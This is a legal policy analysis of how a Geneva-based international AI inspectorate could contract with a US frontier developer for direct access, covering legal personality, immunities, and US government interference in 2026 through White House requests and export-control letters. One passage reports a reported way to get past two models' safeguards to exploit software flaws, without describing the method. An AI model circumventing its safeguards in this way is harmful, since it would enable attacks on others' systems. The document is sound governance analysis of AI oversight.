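Inspectors would visit the developer's London office, among other places, so an English court might have to decide a dispute about it. English judges do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. They applied this rule in the case of the International Tin Council, an international organisation of 23 states and the European Economic Community that tried to steady the price of tin. The Council traded from London until it ran out of money in 1985, owing large sums to banks and metal brokers, who sued the member states.

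The House of Lords ruled against the creditors in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989). Parliament had never enacted the tin treaty, so the judges would not enforce any rights under it. But in 1972 the British government had used powers from Parliament to make an order giving the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate". This order made the Council a person in English law, able to sign contracts. Since the Council was a separate person, its members were no more liable for its debts than shareholders are for a company's. The creditors later settled for a fraction of what they had claimed.

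If the inspectorate leaked trade secrets and could not pay damages, the developer could not expect to recover the money from the twenty governments. It also could not ask an English court to enforce a promise of confidentiality that appears only in the founding treaty, so any promise it wants to enforce there has to be in the contract.

The Tin Council had its order because the United Kingdom was a member. A body that the United Kingdom has not joined usually has no such order. The lack of one nearly defeated the Arab Monetary Fund when it sued its first director-general, Jawad Hashim, and several banks in London. The Fund accused Hashim of stealing about $50 million. The banks argued that the Fund did not exist in English law, and the Court of Appeal agreed, though it found the result deeply unsatisfactory. The Fund had more than $235 million on deposit in London at the time, and if it did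 not exist in English law, it was hard to say who owned the money.

In *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others* (1991), the House of Lords reversed that decision by four to one. Lord Templeman, who gave the main speech, accepted that a treaty could not create a corporation. But the Fund had its head office in Abu Dhabi, and a federal decree with the treaty attached had given it legal personality in the United Arab Emirates. English courts had recognised foreign corporations since at least 1728, when the Dutch West India Company won a case in London, and could recognise the Fund in the same way. The banks also argued that if every member had incorporated the Fund, there must be 21 Funds, and no one could tell which had lost the money. Lord Templeman answered that there was only one head office, board and director-general. Lord Lowry dissented because he thought the decree had recognised an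 international organisation without creating a corporation.

The inspectorate's existence in England could therefore depend on Swiss law. Treaties that Switzerland ratifies become part of its law without a separate statute, and Lord Templeman said that ratification is enough in such countries. If Switzerland is one of the twenty members, the inspectorate should be in the same position as the Fund. If Switzerland is only the host, the founders should make sure that the seat agreement between Switzerland and the inspectorate gives the inspectorate legal personality in Swiss law. Another member's law could also be enough, because the Foreign Office stated in 1978 that it would acknowledge a body with legal personality under the law of its seat or of one or more members.

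An English court may also look at the founding treaty for limits on what the inspectorate can do. In the tin case, the order gave the Council its capacities without limitation, so the judges refused to use the treaty to restrict them. The Fund's treaty, by contrast, had become part of Emirati law, and Lord Templeman compared it to the articles of a company. The possibility that a court will find limits in the treaty is another reason for an express power to contract with developers.

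### American courts and bodies the United States has not joined

The U.S. Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations* guarantees an international organisation the capacity to contract and sue, along with various immunities, only if the United States takes part in it and the President has designated it. The inspectorate would not qualify. After Hashim moved to Arizona, his creditors and relatives tested what happens to a body that does not qualify.

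The Fund had won its case in England, and with interest Hashim owed it more than $130 million. He and his family filed for bankruptcy. They argued that Congress, by giving legal capacity to certain organisations, had denied it to all others. Judge Charles Case of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Arizona rejected this argument in *In re Hashim* (1995). He read the statute as granting government-like privileges to some organisations, and found nothing in it that made it the only way for an organisation to gain access to American courts.

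International law did not help the Fund much. Judge Case quoted the view in the Restatement, an influential summary of American foreign relations law, that a state need not recognise an organisation it has not joined if the organisation has few members or belongs to another region. The Fund won because it was a legal person in the United Arab Emirates. American courts generally recognise a foreign corporation if it exists under the law of its home country, and the judge thought the Fund was similar enough to a foreign corporation for the same rule to apply. The State Department declined to take part in the case.

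One bankruptcy judge made this decision, and other courts do not have to follow it. He also stressed that the issue was narrow, with a creditor pursuing its own former president. If the inspectorate asked a judge to enforce its right to enter a Texas data centre, the judge would probably want the State Department's view and might well defer to an objection. Admitting a state under American sanctions could also cause trouble, so the inspectorate's founders should think carefully before doing so. The Fund's members included Iraq and Libya, and Judge Case warned that American sanctions might affect any money that would reach them.

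Other decisions treat bodies that the United States has not joined as legal persons. The Tin Council had refused to honour three contracts to buy tin from Amalgamet, and a New York court held it to the arbitration clause it had signed (*International Tin Council v. Amalgamet Inc*, 1988). In *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014), the European Community, a forerunner of the European Union, had sued an American tobacco company over alleged money laundering. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that the Community was both a separate legal person and an "organ" of its member states, so it could sue in federal court as a foreign state.

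Judge Case had refused to treat the Fund as a foreign state because no single government owned most of it. The Supreme Court reversed the Second Circuit in 2016 on the reach of American racketeering law, but did not address this disagreement. The European Community is only a rough comparison, because it had powers over banknotes and trade that no inspectorate would have. The inspectorate could appear in court on either view, and the disagreement matters mainly for its immunities.

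Such a body may be able to sue a company more easily than the company can sue it. In *Prewitt Enterprises, Inc. v Org. of Petroleum Exporting Countries*, an American company accused OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation in Vienna, of conspiring over oil prices. The American immunities statute did not cover OPEC, but the rules on delivering court papers, together with foreign law, meant the claim could not go ahead without OPEC's consent. Courthouse News reported that, in a later case, another appeal court left open the possibility of serving papers on OPEC's American lawyers. The developer can avoid this problem by having the inspectorate appoint an agent in Delaware to receive court papers.

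In return, the inspectorate should ask for a clause in which the developer accepts that the inspectorate exists and can enforce the agreement. The clause would help, because a party can usually give up the right to object to an opponent's capacity, but it might not be conclusive. Judge Case decided the objection on its merits despite that general rule, partly because whether a foreign public body may use American courts is a question of national policy.

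### Why the agreement is a contract

In the tin case, Lord Templeman described a treaty as a contract between the governments of two or more states. International organisations can also make treaties, with states and with each other, but companies cannot. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in 1952, in a dispute over Iran's nationalisation of its oil industry. The United Kingdom argued that Iran's 1933 agreement with the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was in effect a treaty, since the League of Nations had helped to bring it about. The court held that it was a contract between a government and a foreign company, and that the United Kingdom was not a party to it. A grand title or the presence of ministers at the signing would not make a direct access agreement a treaty either.

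The parties gain speed from this, since the US Senate does not have to approve a contract or any later change to it.

But the contract does not bind the United States. If an American statute or a valid government order forbids an inspection, the developer must obey, whatever it has signed. If the United States had ratified a treaty requiring the inspection, other members could at least accuse it of violating that treaty. The inspectorate also cannot take the developer to the International Court of Justice, which decides disputes only between states. The parties therefore have to choose their own governing law and way of settling disputes.

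A contract also normally binds only those who sign it. A state that ratifies a treaty can pass a law covering every data centre on its territory, whoever owns it, but the developer can promise access only to what it controls. If a subsidiary owns the Texas buildings and a cloud company owns the chips, both should sign. And if the developer sells its models to another firm, the inspectorate loses access to them unless the agreement requires the developer to make the buyer take on its duties.

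### Which kind of body to create

A treaty organisation is only one of the forms that founders could choose.

| Form | Time to create | Who controls it | What it can sign | How a suspicious home government may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organisation | Usually months or years after signature | Member governments | Contracts and treaties | A group of foreign governments in which it has no vote |
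| Organ of an existing organisation | Months, once the members agree | The parent's members | Usually contracts in the parent's name | Familiar, and open to influence if it belongs to the parent |
| Swiss foundation with a seat agreement | Weeks or months, and longer for the seat agreement | A board chosen under the founding deed | Contracts, and an agreement with its host | Depends on who pays and who sits on the board |
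| Ordinary non-profit | Days or weeks | Its members or board | Contracts | A private evaluator with no immunity |

Some treaty organisations are set up quickly. The Arab Monetary Fund's treaty came into force in February 1977, less than ten months after it was signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years, partly because it needed 65 ratifications. A treaty with twenty founders could require only ten ratifications. The founders could also let a temporary body start work at once, as the signatories of the nuclear test ban treaty did in 1996. That treaty's preparatory commission can make contracts and runs a worldwide monitoring network, although the treaty is still not in force.

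Governments that pay for a treaty organisation will expect to run it, which would worry Washington. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the United States and China lead the proposed coalition from the start. An inspectorate that includes neither country could not reassure Washington in this way.

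An organ of an existing body can start with its parent's staff, bank accounts and legal status. If the parent were the UN, the United States would already have accepted its legal personality. In 1974 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, created the International Energy Agency about nine months after oil-importing states met in Washington, and some OECD members stayed out. But the United States belongs to the OECD and could have blocked the decision, as it could block a decision to create an AI inspectorate there. The parent's functions also limit what the organ can do. The IAEA exists to deal with atomic energy, and it would be difficult to find in its statute an implied power to inspect AI developers.

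Swiss law allows private founders to create a foundation, which is a fund of money and property that a board manages for a stated purpose. The Swiss government can also grant privileges and immunities to some international bodies that are not treaty organisations, if they resemble treaty organisations closely enough. The Global Fund, a large buyer of medicines, began as a Swiss foundation in January 2002, less than a year after Kofi Annan called for such a fund. Its board includes governments, charities, companies and affected communities. It signed its seat agreement with Switzerland almost three years after it was founded. The U.S. Code (2016) lists it as a public international organisation, so Congress has been willing to give that status to a body that began under private law.

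The World Anti-Doping Agency is closer to an inspectorate because it polices rules. It is also a Swiss foundation, though it works from Montreal, and governments and the Olympic movement run it as equal partners. Sports federations accept its code by contract. Governments could not formally bind themselves to a private foundation's code, so they made a separate treaty through UNESCO. Shared control has not kept the agency out of politics. The United States withheld its 2024 contribution after a dispute over positive tests by Chinese swimmers.

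An AI foundation could similarly put American experts, and even developers, on its board. This might reassure the US government, but developers with votes could weaken the inspections of their own laboratories. If they have seats at all, they should have no say over which sites inspectors visit or what the reports contain.

An ordinary non-profit is by far the quickest to set up. A Swiss association generally becomes a legal person once its members adopt written articles showing that they want it to be one. It can sign the same access contract as the inspectorate, and American courts are used to foreign non-profits. But it would have no immunity, so a court could order it to hand over the developer's secrets. It would also be hard to distinguish from the private evaluators that companies already use, unless the twenty governments agreed to rely on its findings.

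For the Geneva inspectorate, a treaty is probably still the best choice. The developer's main reasons to sign, such as access to government contracts and fewer separate enquiries, come from the member states, which are more likely to maintain these benefits for a body they run themselves. But the founders should not wait for the last ratification. A preparatory commission or a small Swiss foundation could sign first, under terms that transfer the agreement to the inspectorate once the treaty is in force. The developer should consent to the transfer in advance, so that it cannot use the handover to renegotiate. It may reasonably want a right to leave if the final membership differs from what it was shown.

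## Which immunities inspectors need and which a company should refuse

The founders of an international body usually give it immunity along with legal personality. Immunity protects the body, its staff or its papers from courts, searches or seizure, so that no single government can use its police and judges to control an organisation that belongs to many. This may be what worries a developer most, because it would be showing its most valuable secrets to people it might be unable to sue. But immunity consists of four protections, and a company can accept some and refuse others.

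### Four separate protections

Immunity from suit stops courts from hearing claims against the inspectorate itself. If inspectors report that the Delaware developer skipped a safety test, investors who lost money could sue the inspectorate in Texas, or a supplier named in the report could ask a judge to block publication. Even a hopeless claim would take a small body months of work, and inspectors might soften their next report to avoid another. The immunity would also block the developer's own claims. If an inspector's carelessness lets a rival copy a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run, the inspectorate could have the developer's case dismissed before a judge looked at the facts.

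Immunity for property keeps police from searching the inspectorate's equipment and creditors from taking it. Inspectors would bring laptops and perhaps their own test servers, which might hold the developer's logs or weights. Without immunity, an officer collecting a debt from the inspectorate could take those secrets along with the equipment. But immunity could also stop the developer from getting a court order to recover a copy that inspectors had no right to keep. It covers only the inspectorate's property, so police with a warrant can still take logs from the developer's own machines, whether or not inspectors have read them.

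The developer benefits most from protection of the inspectorate's papers. Authors sue AI companies over training data, and their lawyers would want to see an inspector's frank notes on what the company's engineers knew. American courts let the parties to a lawsuit demand documents from outsiders, so without protection the lawyers could get those notes. Employees who expected this would say very little in interviews. In exchange for the protection, the developer can't demand the notes itself if it thinks a report is wrong or wants to trace a leak.

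Staff immunity usually covers only official acts. An inspector who tests a data centre's security may try to get past its access controls, which would look like a crime if anyone else did it. Without immunity, a prosecutor who misunderstood the visit could have the inspector arrested, and a manager criticised in a report could sue for defamation. Immunity should not protect an inspector who sells weights to a rival, because that is not an official act, but it probably does protect one who loses a laptop on an official trip. If the inspectorate is immune as well, the developer has no claim against anyone for an accidental leak, which may be the most likely kind.

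### How the United States grants immunity

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 offers all four protections, but only to organisations the United States has joined. The United States must participate under a treaty or an Act of Congress that authorises or funds its participation, and the President must then designate the organisation by executive order. According to the U.S. Code, a designated organisation has the same immunity from suit as foreign governments, its property is immune from search and confiscation, its archives are inviolable, and its staff are immune for acts within their functions.

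The State Department must also normally accept each inspector before they receive any benefit under the Act, and the Secretary of State can end those benefits by telling the organisation that the inspector's presence is no longer desirable (U.S. Code). The United States could therefore keep out an inspector it distrusted, even if it were a member of the organisation.

The President can also grant only some of the immunities. Interpol has only limited privileges on the official list. Environmental Law Reporter's *International Union for Conservation of Nature and Natural Resources* reproduces the order for that organization, which lists the sections that apply: immunity from suit, protection of property and archives, and immunity for official acts. A future administration could choose sections that protect the inspectorate's papers and staff but leave it open to lawsuits.

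Congress has sometimes made exceptions to the requirement of American participation, which the Geneva inspectorate does not meet. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Executive Order Granting Privileges and Immunities* points out that Congress allowed immunities for the African Union, of which the United States is not a member, and it did the same for the European Space Agency. Congress has passed no such law for the inspectorate.

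The developer cannot make up for this in the agreement. Immunity limits the powers of courts, police and prosecutors, and none of them would be a party to the contract, so organisations typically obtain immunities through agreements with the states where they operate, according to Just Security. Even if the developer promises never to sue an inspector, a grand jury could still summon the inspector, or a former employee could bring a claim.

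The inspectorate therefore has no immunity in Texas. In London, its immunity depends on whether the United Kingdom is one of the twenty members and has made an order under the International Organisations Act 1968. In Geneva, it depends on the seat agreement, which binds the Swiss authorities but not courts in Texas.

### Immunity that a president can take away

If the US government became friendlier, the inspectorate might obtain a designation, but it would be unwise to make the agreement depend on one. The President can revoke a designation for abuse "or for any other reason". A designation may also rest on a weak legal basis. In January 2026 President Trump designated the Board of Peace, a new body that his administration had created for work in Gaza. The order, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Federal Register, 2026), records a finding that the United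 States participates in the Board within the meaning of the 1945 Act. That finding is doubtful, according to Just Security, because the Senate had approved no treaty and Congress does not appear to have passed any law authorising or funding participation. Someone suing the Board could ask a court to ignore the designation, and someone suing an inspectorate designated by a similar order could do the same.

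That same month, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. At least five of them, including the International Renewable Energy Agency and the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, held designations under the Act. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), revokes none of them. The United States also left WHO on 22 January, according to HHS's *Fact Sheet*, although Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* questions whether the exit is legally complete.

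The most relevant departure came in September, when the United States gave notice that it would leave the Group of States against Corruption, or GRECO (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). Only Russia and Belarus had left before. Like the inspectorate, GRECO exists to check on others. It monitors how its members fight corruption, and it had held an American designation since 2001.

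There is no public sign that the President revoked any designation in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Code lists eleven bodies that lost theirs earlier, the last in 2005, and all eleven had closed or been replaced by a successor. But an organisation may lose its immunities without a formal revocation, because the Act covers only organisations in which the United States participates. The United States left the ILO in 1977, for three years according to Devex's *How could the US withdraw from WHO?*, and in 1979 Congress passed a law so that the ILO could keep its immunities. It did the same for the UN's industrial development agency in 1998, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. These laws suggest that Congress was not sure designations survive a departure.

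Immunity under a treaty seems sturdier. Victims of the October 2023 attack on Israel and their relatives sued UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, in New York. In April 2025 the Justice Department reversed the previous administration's view and argued that the UN's immunity convention did not cover the agency, which Debevoise's *District Court Reaffirms Immunity of UN Subsidiary Organs Under U.S. Law* (2025) calls surprising. The department also told the court that, under the 1945 Act, the President decides which organisations have immunity and can revoke it (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025). The judge nonetheless found UNRWA immune on the plain text of the convention and gave little weight to either administration's view, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Court Rejects Trump Administration’s Immunity Statement in UNRWA Case*. The plaintiffs appealed. The inspectorate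 has no treaty with the United States, so its agreement with the developer should work without American immunity, whether or not the President later grants it.

### What *Jam* changed, and how the case ended

A designated organisation can still face a lawsuit in the United States. From 1998 the prevailing view, set by a Washington appeal court, was that the Act gave international organisations the immunity that foreign governments had in 1945, which was almost complete (ASIL). The Supreme Court rejected that view by seven votes to one in *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), holding that international organisations have only the immunity that foreign governments have today.

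The case concerned a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India, that the International Finance Corporation had helped to finance. According to the National Law Review, local farmers, fishermen and a village sued the corporation in Washington for negligence, nuisance, trespass and breach of contract. They won in the Supreme Court, but in 2020 the trial court dismissed the case again because their complaint was really about building and running a plant in India, and the relevant exception to immunity covers commercial activity in the United States. The appeal court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a second time in 2022, which left the plaintiffs after seven years with no compensation and no ruling on whether the corporation had done anything wrong.

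Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Immunity of International Organizations Since Jam v. IFC* lists commercial activity and certain wrongs committed in the United States among the exceptions to immunity that now apply. If Washington ever designated the inspectorate, the developer could try to use either exception after a leak, but both are doubtful. American judges decide whether an activity is commercial by asking whether private parties do the same sort of thing, whatever its purpose. It helps the developer that private evaluators sign access agreements with AI companies, but the inspectorate sells nothing and would be doing a job that twenty governments gave it. The exception for wrongs leaves out defamation and interference with contracts, and courts have generally required the whole wrong to take place on American soil, so a leak from a server in Geneva would probably fall outside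 it.

The developer should therefore seek a clear waiver in the contract rather than rely on *Jam*. The 1945 Act lets an organisation waive its immunity from suit "by the terms of any contract", and doing so would spare the developer years of argument about exceptions to immunity.

### What *Wallace* protects

*Jam* concerned immunity from suit, but the leading recent decision on immunity for documents is Canadian. The World Bank's integrity investigators had looked into suspected bribery over a bridge project in Bangladesh and shared some of their findings with the Canadian police, who obtained wiretaps and then charged former employees of the engineering firm SNC-Lavalin. The accused wanted the investigators' files to challenge the wiretaps. A trial judge ordered the Bank to produce documents, reasoning that it had waived its immunity by cooperating.

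The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously reversed the order in 2016. Bennett Jones' *Supreme Court Sustains Protections for World Bank Information Sharing* explains that the Bank's documents stay immune even when police have received and relied on related information. Law Times' *Partial voluntary disclosure of documents did not amount to waiver of immunity* reports that a waiver must be express, and that voluntarily disclosing some documents does not amount to one. The judges also protected the investigators, whom the accused had wanted to question in court.

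An AI inspectorate would want the same rule so that it could warn a national regulator about a dangerous model without exposing its whole file on the developer. The developer would want it too, because the file would contain the developer's secrets. But Canada belongs to the World Bank and had given the Bank's immunities the force of law, while a Texas judge asked to protect the inspectorate's papers would have no such law to apply.

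The decision also has a drawback for people under investigation. Gowling WLG's *World Bank immunity upheld by Supreme Court of Canada* (2016) notes that they are unlikely to see the details of the investigation if prosecutors bring charges, which makes it hard for them to challenge its fairness. The remaining defendants in this case still went free in 2017, when an Ontario judge threw out the wiretap evidence because the police had obtained the warrants on little more than rumour. Luckily for the defendants, this weakness was visible in the police's own documents.

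### Working without immunity in Texas

The simplest precaution is to keep very little in Texas. Inspectors can type their notes straight onto a server in Geneva and carry laptops that store nothing, if American export rules allow the notes to leave the country. Swiss authorities would have to respect the archive if the seat agreement protects it. An American judge can still order someone in Texas to hand over documents they control abroad, and can jail them for refusing. Inspectors should therefore be unable to retrieve old notes unless a colleague in Geneva releases them.

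The developer's own records should stay on its premises. Inspectors can read logs and test models on the developer's machines and leave with only their conclusions. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement similarly allows a state to keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises as long as inspectors can examine it again. The developer could alter a record between visits, so inspectors can also take away a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. The hash of a large log reveals practically nothing about its contents, but it lets inspectors check a year later that they are reading the same log.

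If the inspectorate never holds model weights, no one can steal them from it or seize them with a search warrant, but inspectors could still leak what they remember, and a valuable training method may take only a few minutes to explain. The developer therefore needs confidentiality clauses, which each inspector should sign personally so that the developer has a claim against the individual as well as the inspectorate. The inspectorate should also promise to warn the developer of any court demand for its papers in time for both to oppose it, and the developer should promise not to demand inspectors' notes for use in lawsuits with third parties. A judge could still order the inspectorate to disclose documents to an outsider, but can limit who sees them.

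Insurance can pay for lawyers and accidental damage, but it is unlikely to cover the full value of a frontier model's weights, and policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing. The parties can also exchange indemnities, which are promises to cover each other's losses. The developer might cover claims that outsiders bring over a properly conducted inspection, and the inspectorate might cover losses from a leak. But if the developer paid inspectors' legal bills directly, it would have some influence over them, so it would be better for both sides to pay into an insurance policy in advance. The inspectorate's indemnity protects the developer only up to the amount the inspectorate can pay, so the developer should ask the twenty governments for a guarantee or a deposit in a separate account.

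None of this keeps an inspector out of jail. Written permission gives more protection, because American computer crime law punishes access without authorisation. The agreement should list the systems inspectors may enter and the tests they may run, and inspectors should carry a copy. The company's permission is no defence to offences that do not depend on its consent, such as breaking export law or spying. Inspectors in Texas would risk prosecution for such offences without any of the protection that OPCW inspectors have at a nearby chemical plant.

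### What the company should refuse

The developer gives up fairly little by accepting protection for the inspectorate's papers and its staff's honest official acts. It can also accept protection for the inspectorate's property if the agreement gives the developer a right to recover its own material. It should refuse complete immunity from suit, even though the inspectorate has no immunity in Texas. The inspectorate probably does have immunity in Geneva and the member states, where its money will be, and a future President might grant it some in the United States.

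The arms control model is a poor guide to liability for leaks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW is not liable when its staff leak confidential information, although its director-general may lift a staff member's immunity after a serious breach. Congress softened this for American chemical firms by letting them sue the US government for harm the inspectors cause. An AI developer that signed an agreement without its government would not have this recourse.

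The developer should ask for an express waiver that covers named claims: disclosure of listed secrets, damage to equipment, injury to people and unpaid bills. The inspectorate should grant the waiver when it signs the agreement, because a director-general deciding after a leak would have strong reasons to refuse. The waiver must also cover enforcement. Under the UN's immunity convention, an organisation that agrees to be sued has not agreed to let anyone seize its assets, so a developer could otherwise win its case and collect nothing. The inspectorate will want a cap on damages, because paying the full value of stolen weights would bankrupt it. A cap equal to its insurance plus its deposit is probably the most it can honestly promise.

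The inspectorate should not waive its immunity from legal claims about its findings, because a developer that could sue over an unfavourable report could punish inspectors for doing their job.

Critics object that immune inspectors answer to nobody, and the World Bank case gives them some support. The usual reply is that immunity can be limited to official functions and that the organisation can waive it for particular claims. That reply works only if someone other than the organisation decides which acts were official. Otherwise the director-general could call any embarrassing act official. The agreement should leave that decision to the outside tribunal that hears disputes under it. The inspectorate should provide such a tribunal anyway when immunity keeps claims out of court.

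Even then, a waiver that covers only the developer's claims does not help an engineer whom inspectors wrongly accuse of falsifying a safety test. The engineer has signed nothing, and the employer may prefer to stay on good terms with the inspectorate. The waiver should therefore also cover claims by named individuals who lose their jobs or reputations because an inspector acted in bad faith, although this makes a small exception to the protection for findings.

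## How a home government can stop or limit the agreement

A waiver of immunity does not help the developer if its own government forbids the inspection. The United States would not be a party to the agreement and so could not breach it, but it could stop the developer from complying. It may not need legal powers to do this. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked two American companies to withhold new models from British government testers, and at least one appears to have done so.

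### The White House and the British testers

In early September 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says this was the first time the company had left the Institute out of its pre-release tests. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

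On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on computer security, and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior administration official explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy had applied to "every new frontier model". The White House also wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them, according to a Reuters report, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan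 Chronicle, 2026).

It is unclear whether Anthropic was already acting on a request when it held back Mythos 5.1. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) places the request before the withholding, but the press reported the withholding two weeks before it reported the request. The official's remark about "every new frontier model" suggests an earlier understanding. Anthropic's announcement limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations and mentioned working with the US government to extend access to partners abroad. The company declined to comment to Politico.

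The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, and the British government confirmed the next day that the Institute would keep testing models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He was "very confident" that the testers would see the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

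No known American law barred the companies from sharing the models they held back from the Institute. They had no obligation to share them either, because the Institute's testing is voluntary. In June the President had signed an executive order on frontier models, but Just Security points out that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, and argues that the administration could not have imposed one without a statute.

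Yet the companies had good reasons to treat the request as more than a suggestion. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was approving the lists of partners who could use the two companies' most capable cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. In August it reportedly finished a framework for frontier models but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Anthropic had also received an actual order in June, which took two of its models off the market. A company considering the September request had to weigh disappointing British officials against the risk of another such order.

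This matters for the wording of a direct access agreement. Contracts commonly excuse a party from obligations that the law prevents it from meeting. Such a clause would not have helped a developer in September, because no law prevented it from performing. If the Delaware developer had promised to let the Geneva inspectorate examine each model before release, it would have had to either break its contract or annoy its government, and it would probably have broken the contract. The British testers also had a minister who could lobby Washington for them, and their country was a longtime US ally. The inspectorate would have to hope that some of its twenty members would lobby for it.

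### When showing something counts as exporting it

If the US government wanted to stop or limit an inspection by law, it would most likely start with export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

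An export can take place within the United States. If an engineer in Texas reveals technology or source code covered by the regulations to a foreign national, whether in conversation or by letting them read a screen, the regulations treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Holders of American green cards do not count as foreign, but the regulations expressly count international organisations as foreign persons. When a Dutch inspector reads the developer's training code in Texas, the developer has therefore exported the code to the Netherlands. If she sends detailed notes to Geneva, she also exports to Switzerland.

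However, most exports do not need a licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The Bureau keeps a list of controlled items, and an item that is not on the list can usually go to a friendly country without a licence. The developer's lawyers would need to classify everything on the inspectors' agenda carefully before the first visit, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

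Model weights were briefly on the list. A January 2025 rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations anywhere in the world. The Bureau would have presumed that it should deny each application, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Under that rule, the inspectorate would have been very unlikely to get permission to hold a copy of the weights in Geneva.

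The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still mattered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it from 19 November 2026. This also removed the entry for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. As of December 2026, no entry on the list specifically targets model weights.

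Other entries on the list could still apply to part of an inspection. The list includes technology for making advanced chips, which a supplier's engineer might explain while showing inspectors around a data centre. It also includes technology for developing intrusion software, meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. An exception covers much ordinary security research, but inspectors who test whether a model can write such programs would be safer if they took away only a score and not a working attack.

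### The order that withdrew two models

The Commerce Department can also demand a licence for something that is not on the list. It does this by sending the company an unpublished "is-informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers.

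On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned senior officials about a way to get past the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone.

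A second letter, on 26 June, let some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. By the start of July, Commerce had dropped the licence requirement for both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not determine what changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

If the direct access agreement had covered those models, it would have stopped working on 12 June. Inspectors in London, Geneva and Texas, including any Americans, would have lost access at once. The twenty governments would have received no notice and would not have had a text to read at first.

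The letter's legal basis is open to serious doubt. Commerce relied on its power to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown finds a factual basis for that worry, given the models' reported capabilities. But the regulation is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to require a licence for every foreign person.

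Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. When a customer in Paris types a question and a server in Texas replies, the weights stay in Texas. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* describes the customer as receiving access to a capability rather than possession of technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had told cloud companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the 2011 opinion even let cloud providers employ foreign IT staff with access to customers' controlled data without deemed export licences. In June a bill to give Commerce power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that its supporters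 thought the department lacked that power.

The November rule fits the older view better than the June letter does. To stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of computing power abroad, Commerce required a licence for the chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them for such rentals. It did not declare the renting itself to be an export. This is only indirect evidence, as officials may have preferred the surer method.

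The government has an arguable case. As the export lawyer Loveless (2026) sets it out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it is prudent to stop access first and argue about the details later. Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it went beyond the statute.

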